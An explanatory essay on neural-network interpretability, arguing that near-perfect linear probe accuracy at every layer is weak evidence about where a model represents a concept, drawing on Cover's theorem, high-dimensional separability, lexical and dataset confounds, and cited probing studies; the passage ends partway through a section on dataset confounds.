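# Why near-perfect linear probe accuracy at every layer says little about where a concept is represented

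## What does a layer-by-layer probe curve measure?

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a neural network's internal numbers, such as whether a sentence describes a betrayal or whether the word "for" in a line of code opens a loop. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, like probes because they take little compute to train and don't change the network. They often train one probe at every layer and plot accuracy against depth. The plot is often a flat line near 100%, but this is weak evidence that the network represents the concept from its first layer to its last.

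### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that work on these lists. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer computes a new vector and adds it to the running one. If h_k is the vector at some position after layer k, then

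h_(k+1) = h_k + (output of layer k+1 at that position).

Attention, the mechanism that moves information across the text, means the output at one position can also depend on the vectors at earlier positions. This is how the vector at the token "for" comes to contain information about the code before it.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code, has 24 layers and a residual stream 2,240 numbers wide. A 50-token prompt therefore gives 1,200 activations, each a point in 2,240-dimensional space. People can't interpret these points by looking at the numbers, so researchers use a classifier.

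### The probe and its curve

To train a probe, a researcher gathers inputs with known labels (1 if the concept applies, 0 if it does not), runs the network on each, and saves the activation at one layer, either at a chosen token or pooled over all of them. Write h for that activation. The probe estimates the probability of label 1 as

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

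Here w is a list of weights, one per coordinate of h, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid then maps w · h + b to a value between 0 and 1. This estimate exceeds one half exactly when w · h + b is positive, so a flat boundary divides the space of activations, with one label on each side. Training adjusts w and b while the network stays frozen. Each probe on OpenCoder's residual stream has 2,241 adjustable numbers.

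The probe must be scored on examples it was not trained on. Some researchers set aside a fixed test set, and others rotate which examples are held out. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains probes to tell contexts containing a corrupted value from clean ones, divides its examples into five parts and tests on each part in turn. If a probe can predict a concept on held-out examples, the concept is called decodable at that layer, whether or not the network uses the information.

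Papers report the score as either accuracy or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that fall on the correct side of the boundary. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, so it does not depend on the boundary's position. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both measures have a maximum of 1, and once a probe reaches it, a wider gap between the two groups cannot raise the result.

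Repeating this at every layer and plotting the held-out score against depth gives the probe curve. Each point comes from a different classifier with its own w and b, so the probes at layers 3 and 20 can both score 0.99 while using quite different directions in the activation space. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracks how a concept's direction changes from layer to layer.

### Thermometers in image classifiers

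Classifiers trained on a network's internals became popular in the mid-2010s, mostly for studying language, for example to test whether a layer held a word's syntactic category, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026). The layer-by-layer diagnostic goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers and trained their probes to predict the same classes that the network was learning to predict. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once without disturbing anything.

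Alain and Bengio wanted to use linear probes to characterise layers, follow training and find faults. In one demonstration they built a deliberately over-deep network of 128 layers, with a shortcut past the first half. The network trained, but the probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal. Their best-known result comes from ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, probe error was 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last, and it fell at almost every block in between. Probe error also fell steadily through Inception v3, another image classifier of the period.

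Current practice differs from this early work in ways that matter for flat curves. The label now usually comes from the researcher and often has nothing to do with the network's training objective. It is also usually a yes-or-no question, whereas the ResNet-50 probes had to tell 1,000 classes apart, which left room for accuracy to differ from block to block. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) repeated the method on the larger ResNet152 and found that accuracy levelled off earlier when the label was easier. Accuracy on 300 classes reached its maximum only at the end of the network, after layer 151. Accuracy on the coarse division between animals and objects levelled off around layer 124 and no longer distinguished one layer from the next after that.

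### Present, decodable, used

Probe accuracy rises with depth in ResNet-50, even though later layers cannot gain information about the input. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so this information can only stay the same or shrink. This follows from the data-processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another. Alain and Bengio explain the rise in accuracy by comparing a picture of a lion with a hex dump, a printout of raw file data. The hex dump contains more information, but only the picture would help someone who needs to run from the lion.

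So "the concept is represented at layer k" can mean at least three things. It may mean only that the information is present: some function of the activations, however convoluted, would recover the label. This is a very cheap property. If the label depends on the input text alone, the embeddings of all the tokens together already determine it, whatever the later layers do. (At a single position the information can grow with depth, because attention brings it in from elsewhere.)

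Saying that a layer represents a concept may mean that the concept is linearly decodable there, so that a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to recover it. This is a stronger condition than the activation containing the information. Suppose two coordinates of an activation each take the value +1 or −1, and the concept applies when they agree. The coordinates fully determine the label, but no straight line separates the two corners of the square where they agree from the two where they differ. The best linear probe classifies three of the four corners correctly.

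Or it may mean that the network uses the information, so that changing it in the activation changes the output in the way expected for that concept. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) illustrates how a probe can decode information without that information driving the behaviour. Its probes predict which prompts will push a 70-billion-parameter model into a divergent mode of response, with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) of up to 0.87. The same kind of probe still reaches 0.72 on a model with about 1 billion parameters that never produced such responses. Those prompts are more ambiguous than the rest, and the small model's activations reflect that ambiguity. The second probe cannot be detecting the cause of the divergent responses, because the small model does not produce them.

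A probe curve tests whether a concept is linearly decodable at each layer. High held-out accuracy also shows that the information is present, at least for the kind of examples in the test set, because a probe cannot recover missing information. Information can also be present when accuracy is low, as with the two coordinates above. The curve does not show whether the network uses the information, since a network may not use what a probe can easily decode, or may depend on information in a form that no linear probe can decode. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect on the output.

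Papers do not always distinguish between a concept being decodable at a layer and the model keeping it there. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trains probes at each layer for the carries and result digits of sums, and takes accuracy at or near 100% to mean that the model has formed "a clear and stable representation" at that layer. This is reasonable if "representation" means decodability, but a reader may take it to mean that the model keeps the carry at that layer, which probe accuracy does not establish. *Geometric Evolution Maps* objects to this inference because the layer where a probe best recovers a concept may simply be the layer where the researcher's contrasting sentences differ most in surface form.

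### Scores at the ceiling

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) shows how little it takes for a probe to reach its maximum. Wilam probed OpenCoder-1.5B over the course of its training for 164 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop or the built-in function `len`. For each construct, the probe had to distinguish prompts in which a token serves as that construct from prompts in which the same token appears in another role, for example in a comment, in a string or inside a longer name. The prompts for each construct came from eight structural templates, and Wilam tested each probe on templates it had not been trained on.

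| Training so far | Median probe accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 84 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

No construct reached a score of 0.99 on the untrained network. At each trained checkpoint, 145 to 148 of the 164 constructs did, and the lowest score anywhere was 0.902. The first trained checkpoint comes after 0.2% of the training, so the scores had little room to improve after that. A harder contrast, between `for` as a loop and `for` inside a list comprehension, saturated just as early. However, the margin, which is the signed distance of a held-out example from the probe's boundary, kept changing.

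Wilam also trained probes on shuffled labels, and those scored 0.50. This rules out a leak between training and test data as the source of the high scores, but ruling out easy cues in the prompts takes more demanding controls, such as control tasks. The prompts may contain such cues, because Wilam found that for eight compound statements, including `for` and `with`, the two sets of prompts also differed in the other constructs they contained.

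Wilam probed a single layer, so these figures describe a ceiling across training time, not across depth. They still help in interpreting a plateau, because they show that accuracy can stay flat while the representation changes considerably. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), a companion paper, tracked the 5% of neurons that respond most strongly to each construct. For all 169 constructs analysed, membership of this set was still changing at the last checkpoint, although probe accuracy stayed at 0.998 to 0.999 throughout.

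*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for probes at every layer of four reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In each model, the AUROC is near 1.0 at most layers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that matches the probes' training data, it is high and steady almost from the first layers. On MATH500, a problem set the probes were not trained on, the scores at most layers are close to those on GSM8K. Such a curve is little help in finding the layer that matters.

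Other sweeps are also flat, but at slightly lower accuracy. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed the 16-layer model OLMo-2 1B using 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Before the model was trained, accuracy averaged 0.586 across the layers. After 4,000 training steps it averaged 0.94 and was high at every layer, and it barely changed over the next 32,000 steps.

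Whether the curve is flat can also depend on how the researcher scales or scores the activations. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in four families of small language models. In three families, the AUROC exceeded 0.92 from the early layers on and stayed near the maximum. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, it dropped below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. When the same activations were scored only by their angle to the direction, ignoring their length, the AUROC stayed above 0.95 across those layers. Bouwens found a similar problem in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, using 128 probes on four models. The order in which 16 task categories became decodable changed so much with the scaling of the activations that Bouwens reports only broad early, middle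 and late phases.

Some probe curves start near chance and rise. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) probes a version of OLMo-2 with about 1 billion parameters for whether a piece of reasoning contains an error. The AUROC is close to chance at layer 0 (0.517 on average), climbs to 0.983 around layer 6 and then declines. The low start means that the embeddings alone were not enough for a linear probe to succeed, so the layers had to compute something first. *SkillEval* (2026), which trains probes for six measures of the quality of AI agents' skills, found both flat and rising curves in a single sweep. One measure had an AUROC of 1.000 at every sampled layer, while another rose from 0.508 at layer 4 to 0.943 at layer 20. This contrast suggests that a curve can be flat because of the label and the examples behind it, regardless of what the network does with the concept.

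## How easily are points separated in thousands of dimensions?

Probes score so well partly because they work in a space with thousands of dimensions. In such a space, a flat boundary can split a training set in almost any way, including ways that mean nothing. This explains perfect accuracy on training examples, but not high accuracy on the held-out examples used to plot a probe curve. Accounts of probing often fail to distinguish the two. Held-out accuracy approaches 100% because many coordinates can each differ very slightly between the two classes, and a weighted sum adds up these differences.

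### Cover's counting theorem

Suppose each of N points in d-dimensional space gets one of two labels. There are 2^N possible labellings. A labelling is linearly separable if some flat boundary has all the points with one label on one side and all the other points on the other. For boundaries through the origin, the number of separable labellings is

C(N, d) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1, k).

The formula applies to points in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Researchers call it Cover's theorem, after a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover, but the result is older. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, lists several earlier proofs and traces their method to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. A bias term, which allows a probe's boundary to miss the origin, counts as one extra dimension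 because it acts as the weight on a coordinate that always equals 1.

The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version. Take a separable labelling of the first N points and add a new point. If one of the separating boundaries happens to pass through the new point, a tiny tilt will put that point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two separable labellings. Otherwise every separating boundary has the new point on the same side, and the old labelling extends to only one. It remains to count the labellings that extend in two ways. A boundary that must pass through a given point has lost one degree of freedom, so this is the same counting problem with one dimension fewer, and the answer is C(N, d−1). Therefore

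C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, which is why binomial coefficients appear in the formula.

Four points in the plane are enough to check the formula. With a bias term, d is 3, so a linear probe can produce C(4, 3) = 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The recursion also gives C(3, 3) + C(3, 2) = 8 + 6 = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are the ones that group diagonally opposite corners together. One is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two features is present, and the other is its reverse. This is the earlier example of two coordinates that agree or differ, where the best linear probe classifies three of the four corners correctly.

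In thousands of dimensions the picture changes. Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the share of labellings that are separable, and this share equals the probability that N−1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d−1 heads. For d = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in the language model Llama-3-8B, the shares are:

| Number of points | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,096 | All |
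| 7,000 | All but fewer than one in 10^40 |
| 8,192 | Exactly half |
| 10,000 | Fewer than one in 10^70 |

The share drops abruptly, from about 98% at 8,010 points to about 2% at 8,375, according to the normal approximation that Orhan gives. Cover therefore proposed two random patterns per adjustable weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

Probing datasets are often small enough for this to matter. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes with 4,096 weights on Llama-3-8B for four concepts, using about 5,800 training examples for investigation, 7,200 for democracy, 8,300 for ambition and 10,700 for envy. If the activations are in general position, a linear boundary can fit almost any labelling of the investigation and democracy examples, about one in eight labellings of the ambition examples, and practically none of the envy examples.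 A perfect training score would therefore be uninformative for investigation and democracy but informative for envy.

### Separating one point from many

Cover's theorem counts every labelling, including those that scatter the two labels at random. Labellings that single out one point are far easier to separate. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, study this case. They assume data that someone has already centred and rescaled so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. A point x is then separable from a set of other points if

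α (x · x) > x · y for every other point y,

where α is a threshold of at most 1. The weights are simply the coordinates of x, so there is nothing to train.

For each y, the positions of x that fail the test form a ball of diameter |y|/α. If all points lie in a ball of radius 1 and α is above one half, each failure region fills at most (1/(2α))^n of that ball's volume in n dimensions, a share that shrinks exponentially as n grows. A random x will therefore probably fall outside all of the failure regions, provided that its distribution does not concentrate much probability in a tiny volume. In 100 dimensions, with α = 0.8 and a density up to 3.1 trillion times the uniform one, x is separable from up to 828,180 points with 99% probability. The bound falls to 91 points in 50 dimensions, and in 10 dimensions it guarantees nothing.

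So the number of separable points grows exponentially with the dimension here, compared with Cover's two per dimension for arbitrary labels. An earlier paper, *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), proves the same kind of growth for points drawn uniformly from a ball. Grechuk and colleagues want to repair AI systems with a simple linear rule that could catch one known error, or a small cluster of errors, without disturbing other cases. For probing, this ease of separation is a problem, because if a concept has only a handful of positive examples, a boundary that isolates them is easy to find even in a very large training set.

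### Shuffled labels and held-out examples

These theorems concern the points used to train the classifier. Suppose a researcher labels every example by coin toss and trains a probe that fits all the training labels. The held-out labels are also coin tosses, unrelated to the activations or the training set, so the probe will be right on half of them on average. With 1,000 independent held-out examples, its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.

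Experimental results are consistent with this. When Abdelwahab and colleagues randomised the training and validation labels and scored the probes on the original test set, accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer of all seven models. For the investigation set, some boundary almost certainly fit the random training labels, but it would have been useless on the test set.

*To See or To Please* (2026) reports a similar check on three models that take both images and text. The probe was trained on 1,000 activations, a random half of them labeled 1. Its average accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486 in the three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53. Probes trained on the same kind of activations to tell real images from random noise peaked at 0.99 or above. Here the activations had first been compressed to 128 dimensions, so by Cover's count even the 800 training labels in each round were too many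 to fit perfectly.

A third check shows how choosing the best layer can mislead. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probes four models for correctness in medical question answering. With shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 with the real labels. But the best layer for one combination of model and writing style reached 0.622 with shuffled labels. Picking the highest of many noisy scores can make noise look like a weak signal. The paper concludes that its probes read correctness and "not spurious structure", but the test can't rule out spurious cues, because shuffling also breaks their link to the labels.

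The held-out examples must also be independent of the training examples. If the same words occur in both, a probe can memorise a random label for each word and predict it correctly at test time. Control tasks make use of this possibility.

In Cover's geometric analysis, a new point is ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training labels put it on opposite sides. With random labels in a high-dimensional space, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are two training points per dimension. After that, the ambiguous share falls slowly and is about 1/(β − 1) with β training points per dimension. With 4,096 dimensions and 12,288 training points, half of all new points would still be ambiguous, even in the very rare case where the random labels were separable.

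Cover deliberately left out "bunching according to category". Examples of a real concept do bunch, meaning that their activations differ on average from those of other examples. High held-out accuracy depends on this difference, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a very small one is enough.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has a bell-shaped distribution, with an average 0.1 standard deviations higher when the concept applies. A threshold on a single coordinate, set halfway between the two averages, classifies about 52% of examples correctly, which is barely better than guessing.

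If the probe adds up all 4,096 coordinates, the difference between the class averages grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, to 4,096 × 0.1 = 409.6. If the coordinates vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of that number, to √4,096 = 64. The class averages are therefore 409.6 / 64 = 6.4 standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between them is 3.2 standard deviations from each, so the ideal accuracy is Φ(3.2) ≈ 0.9993, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

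| Shift in each coordinate | Distance between class averages | Ideal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.626 |
| 0.02 | 1.28 | 0.739 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.945 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.9993 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | above 0.9999999 |

(Shifts and distances are in standard deviations.)

The table also shows that accuracy near its maximum barely changes as the shift grows. Doubling the shift from 0.01 to 0.02 raises accuracy by 11 percentage points, but doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 raises accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is on average less than one fewer error in a test set of 1,000 examples. One layer could therefore separate the classes twice as strongly as another and look identical on the probe curve. Wilam likewise concludes that the OpenCoder probes' accuracies are too close to the maximum to rank 169 constructs, 24 layers or 61 checkpoints, and that the area under the curve can't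 rank them either.

The figure of 0.9993 assumes a probe that knows the best weights, whereas a real probe has to estimate them. A simple way is to use the difference between the two class averages in the training set as the weights. With n training examples per class and a true distance D between the classes, the held-out accuracy is then roughly

Φ( ½ · D² / √(D² + 2d/n) ).

The term 2d/n is the noise added by estimation, and it grows with the number of coordinates. For D = 6.4 and d = 4,096, held-out accuracy is about 83% with 20 examples per class, 97% with 100 and 99.8% with 1,000. With 100 examples per class, there are only 200 training points in 4,096 dimensions, so a linear classifier can fit them perfectly with either real or shuffled labels. On held-out examples, however, the probe built from the class averages scores about 97% with real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones.

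Independence is the more fragile assumption. Suppose every pair of coordinates has a correlation of just 0.01 within each class, and all the shifts point the same way. Adding up the coordinates then no longer averages out the noise they share. The distance between the classes falls from 6.4 to about 1 and the ideal accuracy from 0.9993 to about 0.69, and adding more coordinates would barely help. Correlation lowers accuracy this much when the classes differ along a direction in which the activations already vary together. If instead half the coordinates shift upwards and half downwards, a probe can subtract one half from the other, which cancels the shared noise and keeps accuracy above 0.999.

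The width of the residual stream is therefore a poor guide to how much separate evidence a probe has. Grechuk and colleagues similarly note that data lying along a straight line are one-dimensional, however many attributes each point has. So their theorems state the conditions for separability in terms of the data's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data really vary.

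Measurements on real models suggest that the evidence for a concept can still be spread widely. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed activations to a small number of principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and retrained their probe for ambition. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 74% with 20 components, 80% with 80, and 91% with all 4,096 coordinates, so more than half of the gain over 20 components came from beyond the first 80. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, accuracy instead fell from 74% with 80 components to 69% with all 896 coordinates, as one would expect if the extra directions added more estimation noise than evidence.

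### Nonlinear expansion

Adding up weak shifts cannot recover the XOR of two features from those features alone. If each feature is +1 and −1 equally often, its average is the same whether the two agree or differ, so there is no shift to add up. A third coordinate equal to their product solves this, because it is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The probe is still linear, but one of its inputs is now a nonlinear function of the original two.

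Cover's theorem also applies to any fixed set of measurements on the inputs, with d as the number of measurements. For example, 64 inputs and a bias make d = 65, which gives a capacity of about 130 random labels. Adding every square and every product of two inputs raises d to 2,145 and the capacity to about 4,290. Each layer of a neural network also applies nonlinear functions to its inputs, so it can make new combinations of them linearly decodable, whether or not later layers use those combinations.

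Neuroscientists have studied the same effect in brains. Many neurons respond to several variables at once, a property called mixed selectivity. If each neuron's response is a weighted sum of the variables, the corners of the square in the XOR example stay in one plane, and its diagonals remain inseparable. Nonlinear mixing can move the corners out of that plane, making every grouping of them linearly separable. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues used the separability of such groupings to measure dimensionality. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar measure called shattering dimensionality, defined as the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over every way of splitting a set of conditions into two equal groups.

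In their experiment, monkeys saw four images and had to release or hold a button. The correct responses and the rewards depended on which of two contexts applied, and the context switched without warning. Four images in two contexts give eight kinds of trial, and there are 35 ways to split these into two groups of four. Most of these splits don't correspond to any variable the task defines, yet a linear decoder could recover nearly all 35 from recordings in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Average accuracy was 0.70 to 0.75 before an image appeared and 0.88 to 0.89 afterwards.

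Bernardi and colleagues found an even clearer result in a small artificial network. They trained it on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A linear decoder reading the 100 units of the last hidden layer could recover all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 0.96, although the network had been trained on only two of those splits.

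Cover's theorem helps explain this. The average activations for eight digits are only eight points in 100 dimensions, and if they are in general position, a linear boundary can split them into any two sets. A held-out image of a 3 will fall close to the average for 3, so the split also works on new images. Even an arbitrary split can therefore carry over to held-out data when the test examples come from the same few groups as the training examples.

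Bernardi and colleagues checked for this by training decoders on some of the digits and testing them on the others. The decoders then scored significantly above chance only for the two groupings the network had been trained on, odd against even and large against small. Similarly, in the monkey recordings, a decoder could identify the context from one prefrontal area with an accuracy of about 0.9 shortly after an image appeared, but it was at chance on kinds of trial left out of its training.

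Language models also seem to make unneeded combinations of features decodable. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) tried to refute Rohin Shah's claim that a model which linearly represents two features will also linearly represent their XOR, even when the model has no obvious use for the combination. The experiments supported the claim. However, a commenter on the post pointed out that 50% is too low a baseline for XOR, because a probe can reach about 75% by computing only whether at least one feature is present. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the commenter found scores above this level only at the last layer and at training step 16,000.

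Many quantities can also be decoded in arithmetic, where the labels are closely related. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested 108 quantities, such as carries and digits, at five layers of three models with 4,096-dimensional activations. It counted a quantity as decodable if the average activation varied more with the quantity's value than it did when the values were shuffled, a weaker test than held-out accuracy. Of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity, 89% passed. But between 78% and 91% of the pairs of quantities had directions that were closer together than expected by chance. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the last digit of the answer, so a probe trained on that digit may succeed by detecting the intermediate product instead.

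## Why can the first layer already score near 100%?

At layer 0 the activations are just the token embeddings. If a probe scores near 100% there, the differences it adds up, however small, must come from the text. Sometimes the words alone determine the label, as "terrible" usually does for sentiment. In other cases the researcher took the examples of each class from different sources, and the probe can succeed by detecting the source. Later layers can pass either kind of information along, so accuracy can stay high at every layer, whatever the network does with the concept.

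### The same information at every layer

The data-processing inequality implies that no layer can contain more information about a label than the input text does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) proves that, under a mild assumption, every layer contains as much information about the label as the text does.

They worked with BERT, an early transformer that computes a vector for each token from the whole sentence. Write S for the sentence, BERT(S) for the sequence of vectors, and T for a label such as the part of speech of one of the words. Assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences, or for two positions in the same sentence. Someone who has the vectors can then, in principle, work out the sentence, so BERT has an inverse, BERT⁻¹. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

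I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The first inequality holds because BERT computes the vectors from the sentence, and the second because the inverse computes the sentence from the vectors. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal and I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S)).

The assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences, while the vectors vary continuously, so an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely. (The argument ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)

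The proof holds for any label, any layer and any training. It applies to layer 0, where the embeddings in order identify the text, and to a network with random weights, which would not be expected to give two sentences the same vectors. So the whole sequence of activations at any layer contains the information about a label whenever the text does, and no experiment could show otherwise. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but not about the representations.

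At a single token position, the layer 0 vector identifies only its own token. From layer 1 on, attention mixes in information from other tokens, and under the same assumption one vector is enough to identify the whole sentence (or, in a left-to-right model, the text so far).

Layers can differ in how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to study, but they leave defining it rigorously to others. A linear probe is one simple test of it.

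Their experiments suggest that context often adds little to what the words provide. They compared BERT with fastText, a fixed list of word vectors that takes no account of context, and used the best nonlinear probes they could train to estimate how much uncertainty about the label remained. For English they found:

| Label | Initial uncertainty | Left after fastText | Left after BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
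| Part of speech | 3.61 bits | 0.39 bits | 0.23 bits |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 4.48 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.45 bits |

For part of speech, BERT did no better than fastText in six of the eleven languages. BERT's vectors can't actually contain less information about part of speech than fastText's, so the shortfall must come from probes that had too little data to extract it.

### Words in the residual stream

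The theorem would still hold if each layer scrambled the words beyond the reach of any linear probe. Transformers mostly don't do this, and one reason is that their layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Writing out the sum for layer k gives

h_k = h_0 + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer k).

The residual stream at every depth is a sum that includes the token's embedding h_0, so the embedding remains present unless some layer outputs a vector that cancels it.

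Unrelated additions do little damage. A random vector of length r has a component of only about r/√d along any fixed direction in d dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in OLMo-2 1B grow about eightfold in size from the early layers to the late ones. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector eight times as long as the embedding would change the component that a probe reads by about 8/64, or one eighth, of the embedding's length. The researcher also trains a new probe at each layer, which can favour directions that the additions have disturbed less.

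Real layers don't add random vectors, so we have to measure how much information about the word survives. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the input token from its activation. They tested several Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two models that specialise in embedding whole texts. Probe accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the output.

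Word identity therefore does not pass through the network unchanged. But naming the exact token is much harder than the usual probing task, because the probe has to pick one entry from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. A yes-or-no probe only has to separate two groups of words, so its accuracy can stay near 100% in layers where the exact word is hard to recover.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether sentences with the same words have similar activations. Each test item had a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused most of the sentence's words but changed its meaning. The model passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were the closest pair. Failures became rarer in the later layers but occurred at every depth. They were most common around the middle, where the token probes were least accurate, so shared wording can still shape the activations when a linear probe cannot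 reliably identify the words. Even the specialised embedding models often failed when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two objects.

If a concept's direction is unlike the embeddings of related words, that is no evidence that a probe has found something beyond the words. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) compared the directions for concepts such as credibility with the embeddings of words like "reliable" and "dubious". It predicted that the directions would be closer to the word embeddings in shallow layers than in deep ones, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.02 in both (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The paper notes that a shallow feature could still depend on particular words after several layers have transformed them.

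### Concepts that need more than one word

Researchers often average the activations over all tokens before they train a probe. At layer 0, a linear probe on this average is just a way of scoring words. If e_1 to e_n are the embeddings of the n tokens, then

w · (e_1 + … + e_n)/n + b = (w · e_1 + … + w · e_n)/n + b.

Each word contributes a fixed score, regardless of its neighbours or the word order. Such a classifier is called a bag-of-words model. It works well when single words indicate the concept, but it can't handle negation.

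To see why, suppose the probe gives "wonderful" a score of p, "terrible" q and "not" r, and labels a phrase positive if its total exceeds a threshold t. Labeling "wonderful" and "not terrible" as positive requires p > t and q + r > t, so p + q + r > 2t. Labeling "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative requires q < t and p + r < t, so p + q + r < 2t. No set of scores satisfies both. Averaging the scores instead of adding them leads to the same contradiction. This is the XOR problem again, with the adjective and the negation as its two features.

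In a personal blog post, *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) compares the two kinds of concept in Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model. The probes took averaged activations as input. For plain sentiment, with one positive or negative adjective per prompt, held-out accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0 and never fell below about 0.96. None of the held-out adjectives appeared in the training prompts, but the task was still easy because embeddings place similar words close together. A probe that has learned from "wonderful" will probably also classify "glorious" correctly.

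When the label depended on both the adjective and a negation, accuracy was 0.500 at layer 0, 0.73 at layer 4, 0.97 at layer 6 and 1.000 at layer 8. With only 64 held-out prompts, the scores of 0.56 to 0.64 at layers 1 to 3 are hard to distinguish from guessing, but the later rise is far too large to be chance. From layer 8 on, accuracy for both concepts is at or near the ceiling, so only the earlier layers show that one of them required computation. Leung adds that the curve shows when the combination becomes readable to this probe, but doesn't establish where the model computes it.

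*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested probes at six layers of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, two small language models. Probes for single features had an AUROC of 1.000 at all six layers. But a linear probe was not enough to decode the XOR of two features at any of these layers, and the probe also needed products of pairs of coordinates. In these models, then, a perfect score for each feature at every tested layer does not show whether the network combines the features in a linearly decodable way.

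This differs from the result for negation in Gemma and from Marks's experiments, in which XORs of arbitrary features were often linearly decodable. The models and tasks differ too much to say why. A network may be more likely to make a combination of features easy to decode if the combination helps predict text, as negated adjectives surely do.

### When the dataset gives the label away

Even if no single word expresses the concept, a probe can succeed because of how the researcher collected the examples. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, represents three kinds of reasoning differently. They deliberately took each kind from a different dataset because they consider this flawed method standard practice. They used 250 deductive problems from LogiQA 2.0 (logic questions), 250 inductive problems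 from ARC-Challenge (science questions) and 250 abductive problems from αNLI, which asks for the better explanation of two observations. A linear probe at layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

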